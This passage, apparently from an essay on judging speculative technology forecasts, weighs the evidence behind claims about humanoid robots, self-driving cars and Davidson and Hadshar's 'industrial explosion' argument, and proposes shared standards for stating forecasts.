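A safety rule that costs £10 million and would certainly prevent a £10 billion harm is worth adopting if the harm would otherwise have more than a 0.1% chance of happening. Roache is therefore right that a small probability can justify action. But a committee can't use this calculation to decide if it doesn't know whether the chance is 0.001% or 5%, and a more vivid scenario doesn't help it estimate the chance.

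Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback. In 1980, David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described a dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become expensive. A rule on who may keep video from home robots would cost little today, because few households own one. Once companies have sold ten million robots and trained the robots' control models on the video, the same rule might cost billions.

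Collingridge recommended decisions that people can correct later. On this view, people can argue for a cheap, reversible rule now without knowing when home robots will become common, but an expensive or permanent rule would need much better evidence.

Armin Grunwald takes a position between Nordmann and Roache. He accepts that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies, provided that writers make clear what knowledge it rests on. But he classes this work as exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics, which suggests that policymakers shouldn't act directly on its conclusions.

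A scenario can also be useful without predicting anything. Brooks's *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars* explores two possibilities he hadn't seen anyone discuss: that self-driving cars will become social outcasts, and that their owners will behave antisocially. An owner might, for instance, send an empty car round the block to avoid paying for parking. This is worth considering even without a date, because it exposes an assumption in forecasts of lighter traffic that cars will only travel when somebody needs to go somewhere.

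### Warnings that repeat the sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, argued in a 2021 essay that critics of technology often repeat its promoters' claims as warnings. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* discusses this as "criti-hype". For example, a chief executive might say that humanoids will replace factory workers within three years, and a critic might warn that three years is too short to retrain those workers. Neither has asked whether the robots can do the work, even though the two seem to disagree.

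Nordmann and his colleague Arie Rip had made a similar point about nanotechnology. According to Nanowerk's *Ethical discussions concerning nanotechnology are often too futuristic* (2009), they complained that people in ethical debates tended to play along with promoters' grand visions instead of questioning the promises.

The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* also summarises Vinsel's 2024 complaint that researchers who publicly condemn the harms of technology often prefer to study hyped inventions that few people use yet. A researcher who accepted this criticism might write about robotaxis that block junctions before writing about humanoid household robots.

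Vinsel gives a good reason to check where a claim came from, but its origin doesn't make it false. Waymo's promoters said that driverless taxis would work, and in some cities they do. Some companies also don't promote the grand vision. Brooks cites a Wall Street Journal report from December 2025 in which one founder after another tried to calm expectations at a humanoid industry event. The head of Weave Robotics compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer. A critic who warned at the time that humanoids would soon cause mass unemployment would have expected more of the robots than some of their makers did.

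### Words that change and claims that nothing could refute

Predictions can also come true or fail because a word changes its meaning. Brooks recalls that "self-driving car" originally meant a car that no one drove, either on board or remotely, and that people imagined families owning one. Today the term usually means a taxi service. Mitchell likewise mentions attempts to "redefine 'full self-driving' into existence".

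Brooks expects the same to happen to "humanoid". He thinks companies will replace the legs with wheels, fit one arm or three, and use grippers or suction cups for hands, but still call the machines humanoids. Some writers already describe Galbot's pharmacy robot as a wheeled humanoid. Such robots could fulfill a prediction of a million humanoids in factories by 2032 even if no one has solved the problems of walking or human-like hands.

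Changes of meaning aren't always dishonest. Companies learn what customers need, and a wheeled robot may be better for the job than one with legs. It becomes a problem when someone judges an old prediction by the new meaning. The dispute over whether Brooks should count Waymo's cars as driverless shows that sceptics can do this too.

Some words, such as "dexterity", are vague from the start because they have many meanings. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence*, applies Marvin Minsky's term for such words, "suitcase words", to "think" and "intelligence".

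In his 2017 essay, Brooks warns about claims that no observation could refute. He imagines showing Isaac Newton an iPhone. Newton wouldn't understand how it worked, so he couldn't guess its limits. He might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold, and he wouldn't know it needed charging. People who discuss a technology far beyond their understanding are in the same position and can credit it with any power they like. Suppose someone doubts that robots can repair old plumbing, and a believer replies that a superintelligent AI will design one that can. No test of an existing robot could prove the believer wrong.

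Sceptics sometimes make claims that are almost as hard to disprove. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as saying that we are "not on the verge" of replacing people with humanoids in physical jobs. This is hard to test as a forecast because "verge" could mean two years or twenty.

### What sceptics infer from past failures

Sceptics often argue that robots and AI have disappointed people before and will do so again. Many past predictions did fail. Mitchell quotes Herbert Simon's prediction in 1960 that machines would do any human work within 20 years, and Claude Shannon's in 1961 that something close to the robots of science fiction would emerge within 10 or 15 years. She expected the cycle of optimism and disappointment to continue.

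These failures are a good reason to distrust predictions that confidently give a date. They are weaker evidence about any particular machine, because the earlier systems failed for specific reasons. Mitchell explains that the expert systems of the 1980s, which followed rules written by people, were brittle because the rules left out the common sense that experts use without noticing. Robots that learn from recordings have different weaknesses, so they won't necessarily fail in the same way or for as long.

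Brooks's own essay warns against judging a technology's future by its early state, but also makes that mistake. He describes how the US military repeatedly came close to cancelling GPS after the first satellite launch in 1978, and didn't generally accept its usefulness until the early 2000s. Yet to show how far away self-improving AI was, he pointed out that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student after a month of classes. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that by August 2026, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Brooks may have described the gap correctly in 2017, but its size didn't show how quickly it would close.

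Sceptics' claims can also be out of date. In January 2026, Brooks wrote that many humanoid companies' robots had not demonstrated any practical work. By then, Agility's Digits had been doing narrow but practical work for a year and a half, carrying totes for a paying customer.

### The industrial explosion

These criticisms are easiest to test on a text that states its assumptions, such as *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. It argues that AI and robots could eventually make the physical economy grow extraordinarily fast. AI would first direct human workers, raising their output. Robots would then replace the workers, including those who build robots, and the growing number of robots would build still more robots. Finally, microscopic machines might double in number within days or weeks.

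The full argument depends on eight premises:

| Premise | Support | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI can do the thinking that industry needs | The starting assumption | None offered |
| 2. AI direction raises human workers' physical output about tenfold | Differences between average and top workers and firms | Measured differences, but no test of whether AI can remove them |
| 3. Robots become better than people at every physical task | Humans, animals and specialised machines show what is possible | Analogy |
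| 4. Robots and factories can reproduce without human labour | No working example | None |
| 5. Robots at first double in number about once a year | US factory data, wages and robot prices | Measured, then adjusted by judgement |
| 6. Growth speeds up as robots get cheaper to make | Cost trends in other industries | Analogy |
| 7. Raw materials don't stop the growth | Past economies found ways round shortages | Analogy with history |
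| 8. Doubling eventually takes days or weeks | Fruit flies, and an extension of the cost trends | Analogy |

For the second premise, Davidson and Hadshar cite studies suggesting that the best manual workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and that top firms are about three times as productive as the average. They multiply these gains together, then double the result to account for office workers moving into manual work, which gives roughly ten. But nobody has shown that instructions from an AI can turn an average worker into one of the best, whose higher output may come from strength or years of practice.

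The annual doubling rests partly on real data. US manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using about $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. (Davidson and Hadshar write "billion", apparently by mistake.) At that rate, they would need about 2.1 years (5.4/2.6) to produce as much value as their own capital. Davidson and Hadshar reduce this to roughly a year or less by supposing that AI management could make the factories two to four times as fast, a factor that nobody has measured.

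For their other estimate, they suppose that a humanoid costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, which they lengthen to about a year after allowing for new factories and cheaper design work. They assume that the robot has the skills of a productive human worker from the start, so the calculation can't be evidence that robots will acquire those skills. In the main text they put the initial doubling time at about a year, but in an appendix they conclude that it is more likely to be "a few years".

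Binder has since made a similar case using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. He also finds that output could double roughly every year. But Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* makes clear that his method estimates growth assuming labour is free. Better industry data can improve that estimate without making it more likely that robots will provide free labour.

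The sixth premise matters even more for the timing. Davidson and Hadshar admit that they have no trustworthy data on how quickly robots get cheaper as production grows. From other industries, they guess that the doubling time will halve after every one to five doublings. They also calculate that sunlight could power about 10¹⁴ humanoids, over 10,000 for each person alive. Starting from 100,000 robots, reaching that number would take about 30 doublings:

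| Doubling time halves after every | If the first doubling takes 1 year | If it takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 2 years | 6 years |
| 3 doublings | 6 years | 18 years |
| 5 doublings | 10 years | 30 years |

The answer ranges from 2 to 30 years, even if every other premise is true. Davidson and Hadshar's own calculation shows that at the fastest rate, the number of robots would eventually double in less than a second, which strongly suggests that the trend can't continue that far. The comparison with fruit flies, which can double in number within days, is also limited, because flies grow on food that other organisms have made, while a self-reproducing industry would have to begin with ore and sunlight.

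The eight premises aren't independent, because an AI that could run every factory would probably also help to design better robots. If they were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true would be only 17%. Brooks makes a similar argument against humanoid companies by listing twelve things one must accept to believe their promises. Most of these are current shortcomings, such as short battery life and robots that can't recharge themselves, and one advance could remove several at once.

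Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge many of these weaknesses. They call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. They accept that people may choose to stop the expansion, that resources could be a bottleneck, and that another kind of machine whose cost falls more slowly could hold back growth.

Their argument is therefore better than most speculative commentary, but Nordmann's criticism still applies to how people may use it. The argument begins with the words "Once AI can automate human labour" and then moves on to the consequences. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill ask whether authoritarian regimes would have an advantage in an industrial explosion. This is a reasonable question about a scenario, but readers can easily forget that nobody has shown the third and fourth premises to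 be achievable. Newman makes this point about such forecasts with a version of a cartoon in which one step of a mathematical proof is a miracle.

The data give moderate support to the conditional claim that industry could grow very fast if machines could do all the work, but almost no support to the claim that this will happen soon. The slow growth of today's robot population, which last took six years to double, doesn't refute the argument, because the argument's conditions aren't yet met. The second premise would be the easiest to test. Researchers could give workers in randomly chosen factories instructions from an AI and see whether output rose by roughly the predicted amount.

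### Dexterity beyond 2036

Brooks's prediction that "deployable dexterity" will still be "pathetic" beyond 2036 has premises of its own:

| Premise | Support | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Today's robot hands are far worse than human ones | Comparisons of movement, sensing and durability | Measured |
| 2. Companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing | The importance of touch to people | Measured in people, disputed for robots |
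| 3. No other approach will succeed in time | Slow progress in the past | Analogy with history |
| 4. Products arrive years after laboratory successes | Robotaxis and other technologies | Measured, but for different machines |

The first premise has good support. Newman reports that some robot hands have up to 27 degrees of freedom (separate ways their joints can move), compared with roughly two dozen in a human hand. Some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a single fingertip, but nobody has made such tiny sensors survive heavy use. No robot hand combines human flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. However, this is evidence about hands in 2026. Since robots already match people on individual features, the remaining work is to combine those features and make them last, which could take three years or twenty.

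Brooks is confident of his second premise for at least the next ten years. He also argues that learning may be the wrong approach to dexterity, but concedes that this argument "may not hold up". The third premise is weaker still, because an argument about today's training data would be much less convincing if frontier models changed how robots learn, as the Foundation for American Innovation suggests they might. This suggestion is also speculative, but a sceptic who says "not before 2036" has to judge how likely such a change is.

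The fourth premise adds the most to the prediction's plausibility. Even if a laboratory built an excellent hand in 2031, a company would still have to make it cheap, durable and safe within five years. The word "deployable" therefore means that a laboratory breakthrough alone would not refute Brooks, and "pathetic" leaves room for moderate improvements in products. His prediction is harder to prove wrong than a forecast of an industrial explosion by 2036. It is also more likely to be right, because it needs only one of several difficult problems to remain unsolved.

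Brooks also claims that walking humanoids will remain too unsafe to be near people, and his argument for this is more specific. A factory robot has a red button that cuts the power to its motors, but a balancing robot may fall on someone when it loses power. Brooks says that this will remain true "without new types of mechanical systems". This condition usefully identifies what would change the outcome, as long as he says in advance which inventions would count.

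### Standards both sides could share

Enthusiasts and sceptics could make their claims easier to compare by supplying the same four details. Here are two invented forecasts, with invented probabilities:

| | Enthusiast | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Task and conditions | By the end of 2032, a factory will assemble robot arms from bought parts for a month, with at most one worker for every 100 robots | By the end of 2035, no robot on sale will assemble 18 of 20 unfamiliar flat-pack chairs at half human speed without help |
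| Bridging assumption | Robots will learn to recover from most assembly errors | Nobody will make sensitive touch sensors that last a year in daily use before 2033 |
| Probability | 25% | 85% |
| What would change the forecaster's mind | Robots still need help every hour in 2030 | A laboratory robot passes the chair test by 2031 |

Specifying the task and conditions stops either side from changing the meaning of a word later. The bridging assumption connects today's evidence to the prediction and states the "if" that Nordmann says people skip. If the sceptic turns out to be wrong about touch sensors, readers can lower their confidence in the forecast years before its deadline.

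Some people object that a probability gives a false impression of precision when nothing similar has ever happened. A forecaster can answer this by giving a range. Writers who only want to explore a scenario don't need to give a probability, as long as they don't present the scenario as a forecast or use it to demand expensive action.

Anyone who wants action should say what it would cost and whether people could reverse it. If the chance that home robots will be common by 2032 is between 2% and 30%, that may justify a cheap rule about their video recordings, but not a costly programme to retrain every cleaner.
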